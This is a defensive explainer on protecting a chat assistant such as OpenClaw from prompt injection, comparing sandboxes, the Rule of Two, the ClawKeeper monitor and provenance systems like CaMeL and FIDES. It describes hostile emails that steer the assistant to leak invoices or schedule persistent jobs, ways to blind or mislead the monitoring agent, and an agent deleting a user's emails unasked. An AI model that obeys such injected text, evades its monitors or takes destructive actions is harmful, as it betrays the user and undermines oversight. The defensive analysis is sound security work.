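Despite the layer's name, the test can show only how often the software stopped a command or held it for approval, not whether a person would have approved it. If all 18 of the layer's successes had been approval requests, and people had refused them at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, only two or three of those attacks would have stayed blocked. Shan and colleagues leave trials with real operators to future work.

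## Limiting tools and isolating execution

A model can follow instructions in a hostile email, and a person can approve a harmful request by mistake. Containment limits the damage a misled assistant can do even when both happen. An owner can remove tools, run the remaining ones in a sandbox, or restrict the network destinations and credentials available to them. Code outside the model enforces these limits, so the sender can't get around them by rewording the email.

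| Limit | Harm to Mara that it stops | Harm that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No command tool | A misled assistant runs an altered backup.py | It opens the invoices with a file tool and sends them |
| A sandbox without her folders | A command deletes her documents | It sends a stranger the contents of her emails |
| No network connection in the sandbox | A script uploads the invoices | It sends them with a messaging tool outside the sandbox |
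| A fixed list of recipients | The invoices go to the supplier | The wrong file goes to her accountant |
| A mail credential that can only read | It deletes or sends email | It reads her email and repeats it in a chat |

### Removing tools

Nobody can misuse a tool that the assistant doesn't have. OpenClaw lets an owner allow or deny tools at several levels, such as the whole gateway or a single agent. According to OpenClaw, each level can only narrow the previous ones, and a denial always wins. If the levels allow the sets of tools A₁, …, Aₙ and deny the sets D₁, …, Dₙ, a run gets

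(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) \ (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ).

If Mara denies the command tool for the whole gateway, a careless setting for one agent can't re-enable it, and neither can turning on a sandbox.

Developers can also remove part of a tool. OpenClaw first used lists to limit the model's settings tool. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the current version of that tool can't write settings at all, so the developers no longer have to keep a list complete. The tool can still read settings and start updates, and it remains reserved for the owner because the settings can contain secrets.

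The task-scheduling tool needs similar care because its effects outlast the conversation. If the assistant followed an instruction in the supplier's email to schedule a nightly job, the job would keep running after Mara deleted the email.

### What a sandbox confines

When an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, commands and file tools run in an isolated environment, while the gateway stays on the host machine. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the standard version, a Docker container with no network connection and a workspace of its own. Commands in the container don't inherit the host's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys.

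With these settings, the container has no access to Mara's documents, so a misled assistant can't delete them and backup.py can't copy them. To make the backup work, she could give the container read-only access to her documents and write access to the second disk. OpenClaw blocks folders outside its own workspaces by default, so she would have to turn on an override whose name begins with "dangerously". A misled assistant could then read every document and overwrite old backups, but it couldn't change the originals.

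Read-only access can still expose a file's contents, because a command's output goes back to the model, outside the container. If Mara permits a messaging tool, the gateway sends the messages, so the container's lack of a network connection doesn't stop them. OpenClaw's default tools for sandboxed sessions don't include one for sending chat messages or email, but an assistant that sends invoices to Mara's accountant needs one. Even without a messaging tool, the assistant's reply goes to whoever started the run, so Jonas could ask about an invoice and read its contents in the answer.

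A sandboxed assistant can also cause harm outside the sandbox through the files it changes. If the container can write to the folder that holds backup.py, a misled assistant can alter the script, and the damage happens when Mara next runs it on her own computer.

An owner also has to check which sessions use the sandbox. The "non-main" mode covers every session except the agent's main one. Lena's group has its own session, so her runs go into the container. Jonas's direct messages share the main session by default, so his commands would run directly on Mara's computer. If Mara gives each sender a separate session, Jonas's runs move into the sandbox, and so do the runs she starts from her own chat account. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, so Lena's run could read a file that Jonas's run left behind. A stricter setting creates a container for each session.

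OpenClaw also has an "elevated" mode that lets commands run outside the sandbox. This is useful for jobs the container can't do, but those commands run without the container's protection.

### The default and the 39 advisories

OpenClaw's owners have to turn on the sandbox themselves. TechSpot reported that it remained off by default in version 2.0, and OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* still listed "off" as the default in September 2026. Commands also run without approval prompts by default, so on a new installation a misled model can access Mara's files without needing approval or being confined to a container.

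A practical reason for this default is that beginners might otherwise think the assistant was broken. The standard sandbox needs Docker and a software image, and sandboxed runs fail until the owner has built that image. The basic image also lacks some common software, and the container can't download more without a network connection.

Beginners are the least likely to turn on a protection they haven't heard of. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, argue that OpenClaw grants extensive privileges without matching safeguards. They offer a skill that applies important security settings for the user. They also report that joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its international partners classified autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for 2026. That classification makes it harder to justify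 relying on owners to set up containment themselves.

A sandbox can fail even when it is turned on. Of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified, 39 concerned the container boundary. Of those, 41 percent were serious (2 Critical and 14 High), close to the 45 percent for the gateway's connections. The researchers conclude that OpenClaw didn't enforce isolation itself, so the strength of the isolation depended entirely on how the container software was configured. Some of that configuration, including which folders and networks a container could reach, came from the agent's own tool calls, so a misled model could help set the limits meant to contain it.

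OpenClaw's current checks address part of this problem. They prevent a container from sharing the host's network, and they block access to system folders, Docker's control socket and common locations for passwords and keys. A list of dangerous folders can have gaps, as the list of forbidden settings did. The rule that blocks everything outside the workspaces is safer if the owner leaves it on. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

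### Destinations and credentials

An assistant that fetches web pages or email needs some network access. In OpenClaw, the simplest way to provide it inside a container is a general outbound connection, but a script run by a misled assistant could also use that connection to upload files. Other products restrict the destinations. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks all outbound web traffic unless a rule permits it. The sandbox also blocks other kinds of traffic, including the lookups that translate website names into addresses, which attackers can use to secretly send out data.

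NemoClaw needs its operator's approval before connecting to an unlisted destination. But NVIDIA permits Telegram and the code-sharing site GitHub by default, and an attacker can have an account on either. A rule that permits all of Telegram allows messages to the supplier as well as to Mara. To stop the invoices, the rule has to restrict who can receive messages.

Credentials also need limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing what its holder is authorized to do there. Mara could give the assistant a read-only mail credential, or a separate mailbox to which she forwards selected messages. Signing the assistant into her personal Apple or Google account, which OpenClaw advises teams against, would give it access to far more than the task requires.

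Version 2.0 also keeps passwords out of the chat history and the model's input when users enter them on request. This prevents the model from repeating a password, but not from misusing an account that the software has already opened for it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Capabilities that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of the following:

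- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

Mara's assistant has all three, because it can open her invoices, it reads the supplier's email, and it can send messages. Willison advises users to avoid the combination, because nobody knows how to prevent injections with complete reliability. He counts making a web request, loading an image, and giving the user a link to click as communication, since each can carry data out. Even an assistant that can write only to Mara could leak invoice details by putting them into a link to the supplier's website, if she clicked it.

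Willison's advice still applies to the best models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, because an attacker can keep sending emails. His claim that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent is too strong for those models.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's list. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

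- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a new session, the agent shouldn't act autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Let a, b and c be 1 if the session has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The agent may then work unsupervised only if

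a + b + c ≤ 2.

The main difference between the rules is that Meta's property C covers changes as well as communication, while Willison's third condition covers only communication. If the supplier's email got the assistant to delete Mara's documents, the attack would need property C but not Willison's third condition, because nothing would leave her computer.

For an assistant that reads strangers' messages, a = 1, so it can have only one of the other two properties.

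| Properties | What the assistant could do for Mara | What a hostile message could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Summarise her inbox and draft replies | Distort the summary or a draft |
| A and C | Answer strangers using public information | Make it send false or offensive answers |
| A, B and C, with supervision | Send the replies after she approves them | Harm her if she approves the wrong one |

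An assistant that stopped reading strangers' messages could run backups and send invoices unsupervised. Meta suggests that such an agent could process email only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This protection is incomplete because even a close friend can unknowingly forward an infected document.

An agent can also change properties during a session if it doesn't change back. Suppose Mara asks how to correct an invoice. The assistant could search the web with no access to her files (A and C), then lose its ability to communicate or change anything before it opens the invoice (A and B). It must not regain that ability in the same session, because the model's input may still contain both a hostile web page and her private data. This is easy to get wrong in OpenClaw's long-lived sessions, because removing the web tool doesn't remove what the assistant has already read.

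### Do useful assistants need all three?

One objection to limiting tools is that people want an assistant because it can read their messages, use their files and act for them. Shea-Blymyer, a specialist interviewed by Fortune (2026), describes a "fundamental tension" in such systems, since more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

Many tasks don't need every capability at once. Mara's inbox summary doesn't need a tool for sending files, and her monthly invoices don't require the assistant to read new email. She could run these jobs in separate sessions with different tools. If one job needs every capability, she can restrict the risky one, for example by having code allow invoices to go only to her accountant's address. Meta counts an agent that can email only trusted recipients as lacking property C.

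How people use OpenClaw gives this reply some support. TechSpot reported that OpenClaw's remaining users tend to give it narrow jobs, such as watching an inbox and alerting them on Telegram when something matters. An assistant that can alert only its owner fits the Rule of Two, as long as it can't change anything else. TechSpot's report is an impression from online forums, though, and people who wanted a more general assistant may have moved to other products.

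The objection still holds for open-ended requests. "Sort out the invoices" might require the assistant to read a supplier's email, compare it with private records and send a correction to an address it has never used. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't fit some uses people want, especially background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It is exploring oversight by other AI agents, which would make the protection depend on a model's judgement again. Designs that separate planning from reading are meant to preserve more of the assistant's usefulness without that dependence.

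Neither rule covers an assistant's own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks OpenClaw to organise old emails, and it treats many as expired and deletes them. No attacker is involved, so an agent that processed only trusted email could satisfy the Rule of Two and still do this. Giving the agent a credential that can't delete email would prevent it.

### A hardened configuration

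OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* provides a strict configuration that owners can copy and then loosen for agents they trust.

| Setting | Effect for Mara | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway accepts only local connections and requires a long random token | Other machines can't connect directly, and guessing the token is impractical | Her phone's OpenClaw app needs extra setup to connect |
| Each sender has a separate session on each channel | Jonas's messages stay out of her conversation history | Her Telegram and WhatsApp conversations are separate too |
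| The assistant has messaging tools, but no command, file or automation tools | It can't run backup.py or open the invoice folder | It can't do either for her |
| Host commands are denied, and elevated mode is off | Commands stay blocked on her computer even if she restores the command tool | She has to change several settings to allow one command |
| File tools are limited to the workspace | If she restores them, they can't reach her other folders | She has to copy files into the workspace |
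| An agent can read only its own sessions and can't contact other agents | An agent for the group can't read her personal agent's sessions | Her agents can't share work |
| WhatsApp uses pairing, and groups require a mention | Strangers can't start a direct chat, and ordinary group talk doesn't start a run | She has to admit people and mention the assistant |

The assistant can still answer questions and pass on messages, but it can't do either of the jobs Mara wanted most. She could create a second agent that only she can address, and give it the command tool in a sandbox with access to her documents and backup disk. That agent could run the backup without giving Lena's group a command tool. If she thinks someone in the group might attack her, she still needs a separate gateway.

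The configuration also doesn't stop the assistant from sending messages to other conversations and channels, so Lena could use the group to ask it to write to Mara's accountant. Mara should add OpenClaw's separate restriction, which confines messages to the current conversation.

The other gap is that a run Jonas starts could look up Mara's conversation if they use the same agent and its messaging tools include those for listing and reading sessions. Their separate sessions would both belong to that agent, and the configuration blocks the tools for starting sessions and sending messages into them, but not the tools for listing and reading them. Mara can close this gap by limiting each run to its own session or by giving Jonas a different agent.

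OpenClaw also offers a lighter configuration with only the private gateway, pairing and the mention rule. It keeps the assistant useful and prevents strangers from starting runs, but text in the supplier's email can still lead the assistant to use any of its tools.

### ClawKeeper, a monitor outside the assistant

Owners who need powerful tools can add a monitor that watches how the assistant uses them. Liu, Li and colleagues released one with three layers, *ClawKeeper*, in March 2026. The first layer puts security rules into the model's instructions and scans the system on a schedule. The second is a plugin that checks settings and looks for known threats while OpenClaw runs. The third, called the Watcher, is a separate AI agent that follows the assistant's actions and can stop an action or require a person to confirm it. The Watcher can run on the owner's machine or on a remote server.

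Liu and colleagues rated the layers as follows. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Layer | Safety | Works with other systems | Easy to update | Running cost | Difficulty of setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Plugin | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Watcher | High | High | High | Medium | High |

They rate the instructions lowest for safety because the model may not follow them, and an attacker can tell the assistant to delete them. The plugin enforces its rules in code, but it can miss an attack that doesn't match a known pattern. Willison similarly criticizes commercial filters that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

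The Watcher is rated highly because it runs separately from the assistant, so an assistant misled by the supplier's email can't easily switch it off. Liu and colleagues also report that ClawKeeper outperformed existing defences, but they designed both the system and the evaluation, so independent tests would be more convincing.

The separation is also incomplete. The Watcher relies on skills and plugins inside OpenClaw to report what the assistant is doing, so an attacker who controlled the gateway might be able to block or falsify those reports. The Watcher is also an AI agent, so if the reports include the supplier's text, the same injection could mislead it. Liu and colleagues count its ability to update its own skills and memory as an advantage, but an attacker might use that ability to teach it that a harmful action is normal. If the Watcher runs on a remote server, Mara's private conversations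 may have to go there.

They argue that a separate monitor eases the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the assistant can handle the task while the Watcher handles security. That may reduce conflicting instructions within one model, but Mara still loses time when the Watcher stops a legitimate invoice. The Watcher also has to recognise each harmful action, whereas a recipient list blocks the supplier's address regardless of what his email contains. For Mara, the Watcher makes most sense as an additional check on tools that she can't restrict this tightly.

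## Tracking where instructions and data come from

A list of permitted recipients can keep the assistant from sending Mara's invoices to the supplier. But if her group chat is on the list, the assistant can still post part of a private email there, because the list restricts only where a message goes. To prevent that, the software has to track where the text came from. A provenance label attached to a piece of data records its source and who may see it. Ordinary code can check these labels before each tool call, so Mara's safety doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack.

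Suppose Mara asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's latest email and post the summary to the group, where Jonas and Lena will read it. The email contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the invoice folder to an outside address.

### Six patterns for handling outside text

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text has little or no influence on its actions. Each makes the agent less flexible.

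| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't read an email, so it can't summarise one |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text | It can't add a step because of something it learns on the way |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The step that combines the answers can't use anything else in the documents |
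| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | The planning model can't see what the other one read |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the outside text | The program has to anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the input before the model writes its answer | The answer can't reflect details of the request |

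Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three patterns for an assistant that handles email and a calendar: planning in advance, writing a program, and using two models. They expect these patterns to interfere little with most requests, because outside text should rarely determine which actions such an assistant takes. Outside text doesn't determine the actions for Mara's summary, since she has already named both steps.

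Other patterns suit narrower jobs. An action selector could start backup.py, because starting the script requires no outside text. Map-reduce fits the monthly invoices. A separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice from this month, and the assistant then sends the matching files to the accountant. Text in a hostile file could cause that file to be included but couldn't change the recipient. Context minimisation deals with hostile requests from users, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a discount.

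A fixed plan prevents the supplier from adding a second message, but it doesn't determine whether Lena may read the first one.

### The two label rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a trust level and a set of permitted readers. When the software combines the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the result gets these labels:

trust(result) = min(trust(x₁), …, trust(xₙ))
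readers(result) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

A result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input, and the software may show it only to people allowed to see every input. Trust labels can also list everyone who might have written the data. The result's list is the union of its inputs' lists, because anyone who wrote part of the input may have influenced the result.

The software can then make two checks. An action with consequences has to rest on trusted data, and a message may go out only if everyone in its audience is a permitted reader:

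audience ⊆ readers(message)

Costa and colleagues suggest the sender and recipients as a reasonable set of readers for an email. Mara's request then works out as follows.

| Item | Trust | People who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Mara and the supplier |
| The summary | Untrusted | Mara and the supplier |

The group's audience is Mara, Jonas and Lena. Jonas and Lena aren't permitted readers of the summary, so the second check blocks the post, even if the email is harmless.

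That seems too strict, because Mara has just asked the assistant to show Jonas and Lena the summary. Costa and colleagues also allow a looser policy that makes only the trust check and assumes a disclosure was intentional if a trusted request led to it. But Mara made her request before she knew what the summary would contain. A better compromise would be to show her the finished text and ask whether Jonas and Lena may see it.

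The readers rule is more useful if she asks for a summary of her whole inbox. Suppose it also contains an email from her doctor. The permitted readers are then

{Mara, supplier} ∩ {Mara, doctor} = {Mara}.

The supplier's email could contain an instruction for the model to include the doctor's news in the summary. The check would still block the post, however well the model disguised the news.

### CaMeL

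CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison had proposed two years earlier. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle Mara's request roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives Mara's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email = find_latest_email(sender="supplier")
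summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email", email)
post_message(group="Friends", text=summary)
```

2. The interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out these lines, fetches the email and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools. This model may be fooled by the supplier's line, but it can only return text.
4. The interpreter stores that text as the summary, with labels that reflect the email it came from.
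5. Before posting, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool call and the labels of its arguments and then allows or refuses the call.

The invoice folder isn't sent because the program has no step for sending it, and the model that read the supplier's line can't add one.

Labels also help against harmful data that contains no injected instruction, such as a fraudster's account number in an emailed invoice. A policy for the payment tool could require account numbers to come from Mara's own records. CaMeL would then reject a number taken from the email, and Mara would have to confirm a new supplier's number herself.

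CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, also examines the program before it starts. It maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules about order, such as requiring confirmation before a certain action. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and can use it to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. It also leaves checks that depend on who can read the data to CaMeL, since the readers may be unknown until the program runs.

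### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents.

For Mara's request, the planning model would fetch the email into a variable, have a second model summarise it, and pass the variable containing the summary to the messaging tool. The policy can require that the recipient come from Mara's trusted request while allowing untrusted text in the message.

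Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text before it can continue. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. A second model reads the emails and returns only yes or no. If the result is yes, the second model extracts the details into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

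A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits. The supplier could cause a false yes and get a fake meeting into Mara's calendar, but he couldn't fit an instruction about invoices into that answer. The answer still comes from untrusted text, so the policy needs an exception for such narrow answers.

### Replies in a shared chat

Costa and colleagues check tool calls in their examples but treat the assistant's reply to its user as harmless. That works in Mara's direct chat, but in the group Lena also reads the reply, so the software has to check it like any other message. Costa and colleagues' design permits this.

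The software should determine the audience from the channel's member list, because an injection could mislead the model about who is in the group. The list can also change. If the service shows old messages to new members, someone who joins next week can read a summary that the software approved for today's group.

Even a refusal can reveal private information. If the assistant tells the group that it can't share a message from Mara's doctor, Lena learns that the message exists. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system called FlowSeal, whose checker therefore returns only "safe" or "blocked". The checker compares the outgoing text with every protected record that might have influenced it, so it can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as copied passages. The paper also claims that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model, but Costa and colleagues describe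 FIDES as using code to check the labels before a tool call.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules about tools and their arguments instead of labels on data. For Mara's request, the rules might allow the assistant to read the supplier's latest email and post to this one group. Progent's code blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads outside text. It can propose changes as the task proceeds. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

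A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison. If the supplier's email leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending the invoice folder, the solver detects that the policy would allow more than before, so the change needs approval. This requirement resembles OpenClaw's rule that a party may grant only permissions it already holds.

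Progent's rules don't track where an argument came from. If the policy allows a message to the group to contain any text, that text can include news from Mara's doctor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, along with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues used it to compare three agents running on GPT-4o. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks.

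| Setting | No label checks | Checks, with all data in the conversation | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the unprotected agent and none against either agent with checks. Hiding data in variables let FIDES complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise have prevented, but it still completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

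The perfect security result depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but Mara can't know in advance where an attack will appear. They also didn't count attacks that changed only the text of a result.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, while the agent remained about as useful. In that test, the software automatically approved every proposed expansion of the policy. The low rate therefore shows mainly that the model proposed suitable rules, since nobody could refuse a bad one. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

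Only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates needed approval. That can still mean frequent interruptions in a long task. If a task had ten updates and each independently had a 6 percent chance of needing approval, the chance of at least one prompt would be

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and gave each agent its own CaMeL protection. The attack success rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent with GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

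GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL gave it no measurable security benefit on that test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the test's fixed attacks. Losing tasks to CaMeL is easier to justify for an assistant that can send Mara's invoices than for one that only shows her summaries.

### When the next step depends on the email

Mara's request names every step, but a request such as "Do what my accountant asks in her email" leaves the steps to the email, so a planner that can't read the email can't determine which tools the task will need.

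Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the necessary actions depend on data the agent has yet to read. Their percentages imply that about 20 of the 97 tasks depend on such data. The share is only 5 percent in the office setting but about 43 percent in Slack and 44 percent in banking, where many tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocks many of these tasks, as intended, because it can't distinguish a genuine instruction in a file from a planted one.

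In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, most task failures under CaMeL also occurred because the planner had committed to its steps too early. Sometimes an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, and the program continued without detecting the substitution. In Mara's case, the assistant might fail to find the latest email and post a summary of last month's.

A planner can write plans that cover more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the approach to agents that operate a computer's screen, reports that better prompts and more checks within the plan improve performance considerably. But each extra branch is another choice that outside text can influence. If Mara's program forwards urgent emails to her accountant, the supplier can get his email forwarded by writing "urgent", though he still can't create a new branch that sends the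 invoices elsewhere.

In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), the planning agent receives a reference number and a short summary for each protected item. A separate program retrieves the full item only when it carries out an approved action. If someone changes the recipient after approval, that program does not send anything.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, this reduced the attack success rate from 31.48 to 0.64 percent, or about four of 629 attempts, but ordinary task completion also fell from 70.1 to 60.8 percent. Each text field in a summary can still contain up to 512 characters, which is enough for a hostile instruction. If the planner follows one, SecureClaw relies on its policy to refuse the proposed action.

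Mail servers can often verify the domain an email came from, but not who wrote the text or whether someone has taken over the account. Instead of fully trusting her accountant's emails, Mara could more safely let them trigger a few named actions, such as sending the accountant this month's invoices, and require approval for the rest.

### When labels spread

The label rules can only make data less trusted or reduce the number of people who may read it. As labels accumulate in a long conversation, they can become so strict that almost every action needs an exception. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this accumulation "label explosion".

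OpenClaw's shared main session would have this problem if it used strict labels. Suppose the session contains the supplier's email, which only Mara and the supplier may read, and a message from Jonas, which only Mara and Jonas may read. Anything the model writes with both in its input is for Mara alone:

{Mara, supplier} ∩ {Mara, Jonas} = {Mara}

The assistant could no longer answer Jonas, even to tell him the time. In Costa and colleagues' Slack tests, task completion fell from 93.3 to 20 percent when they checked labels but left all data in the conversation.

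Mara could approve each exception, but she would soon get frequent prompts, which people tend to accept without much thought. Separate sessions would help more, because the assistant could answer Jonas without the supplier's email in its input. FIDES keeps labels from spreading by hiding data in variables. Another method identifies which messages influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from only those messages.

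*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests labels that estimate how much information a result carries from each source. Such labels would permit more messages, but a low estimate could let a private detail through.

### False content and indirect clues

The supplier can do harm without changing the plan. His email might get the second model to write that everyone in the group must pay a deposit on a certain website. The program would still summarise one email and post one message, as Mara asked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that when a reading model has been misled, its output can also carry a new injection to whoever receives it. Another assistant in the group might then follow that injection.

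Limiting the second model's output to an amount and a due date would help. Ordinary code could then put them into a fixed sentence. The supplier could still give a false amount, but he couldn't add a link.

Information can also escape without appearing in a message. Suppose Mara tells the assistant to post "Dinner is cancelled" if the supplier's invoice is above 1,000 euros. The message contains only her words, but anyone who reads it and knows the condition learns that the invoice is above 1,000 euros. FIDES tracks the data that goes into a message but doesn't prevent people from inferring data from the assistant's actions. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many useful tasks.

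CaMeL's interpreter can also miss that a value depends on untrusted data. Suppose a program first sets "late" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the email mentions a delay. If the email doesn't mention one, "late" may keep its trusted label, even though its value depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit this criticism to Garby and colleagues, who also found that CaMeL can leak information by repeatedly retrying failed programs.

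*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for these indirect influences as well as copied content. On the researchers' own test of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5 percent of the flows from a source to an action, and 92.1 percent of its reports were correct. Its combined score on these two measures was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. But NeuroTaint analyses an agent's records afterwards, so it could help Mara discover a leak but not stop it.

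### Labels lost between agents

An assistant can lose a label when it passes work to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the information to an outsider.

The first agent read the database, and the coordinating agent stored the result as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

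Mara's request could fail the same way if one agent summarised the email and asked another to post it, because the second agent would receive the supplier's line as part of a request that appeared trusted.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The second agent's planner would receive "Post the attached text to the group", while the summary stayed in a labelled variable. The software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. This change stopped all the attacks in their test, but it reduced completion of the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

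The same problem could arise later in Mara's group if the assistant stores its posted summary as an ordinary earlier reply. On its next run, the assistant may treat the supplier's words as its own, so the label has to stay with the text in the conversation history too.

### Who writes the policy

All of these checks depend on someone choosing the right labels and rules. If Mara's mailbox software wrongly labels every email as readable by her whole group, CaMeL will enforce those labels.

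CaMeL's policies are Python functions, which most owners can't write. Progent lets a model draft rules for each task, but Mara still has to recognise a bad expansion of those rules when the software prompts her about it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

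Developers could supply most of the rules. Messaging services already list a group's members, and emails list their recipients, so software can create many of the reader labels without asking Mara. A sensible default would require her approval before anything from her mailbox goes to a group. Progent also supports permanent rules that a policy for one task can't override. Mara could use one to allow invoices to go only to her accountant.

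### Use in chat assistants

It is unclear whether any chat assistant in public use enforces provenance labels in this way. The evidence for CaMeL and FIDES comes from research prototypes. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, an existing agent product, and to two agent-building toolkits, but tested them in simulated environments. OpenClaw's markers around outside text don't enforce provenance, since they rely on the model to heed them.

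In OpenClaw, Mara could imitate part of the two-model design by giving one agent access to her email and another permission to post to the group. But if the first agent sends free text to the second, that text can include the supplier's instruction. For an occasional summary, it would be safer if the email agent had no tools for sending anything and showed the summary only to Mara, who could then copy it into the group.
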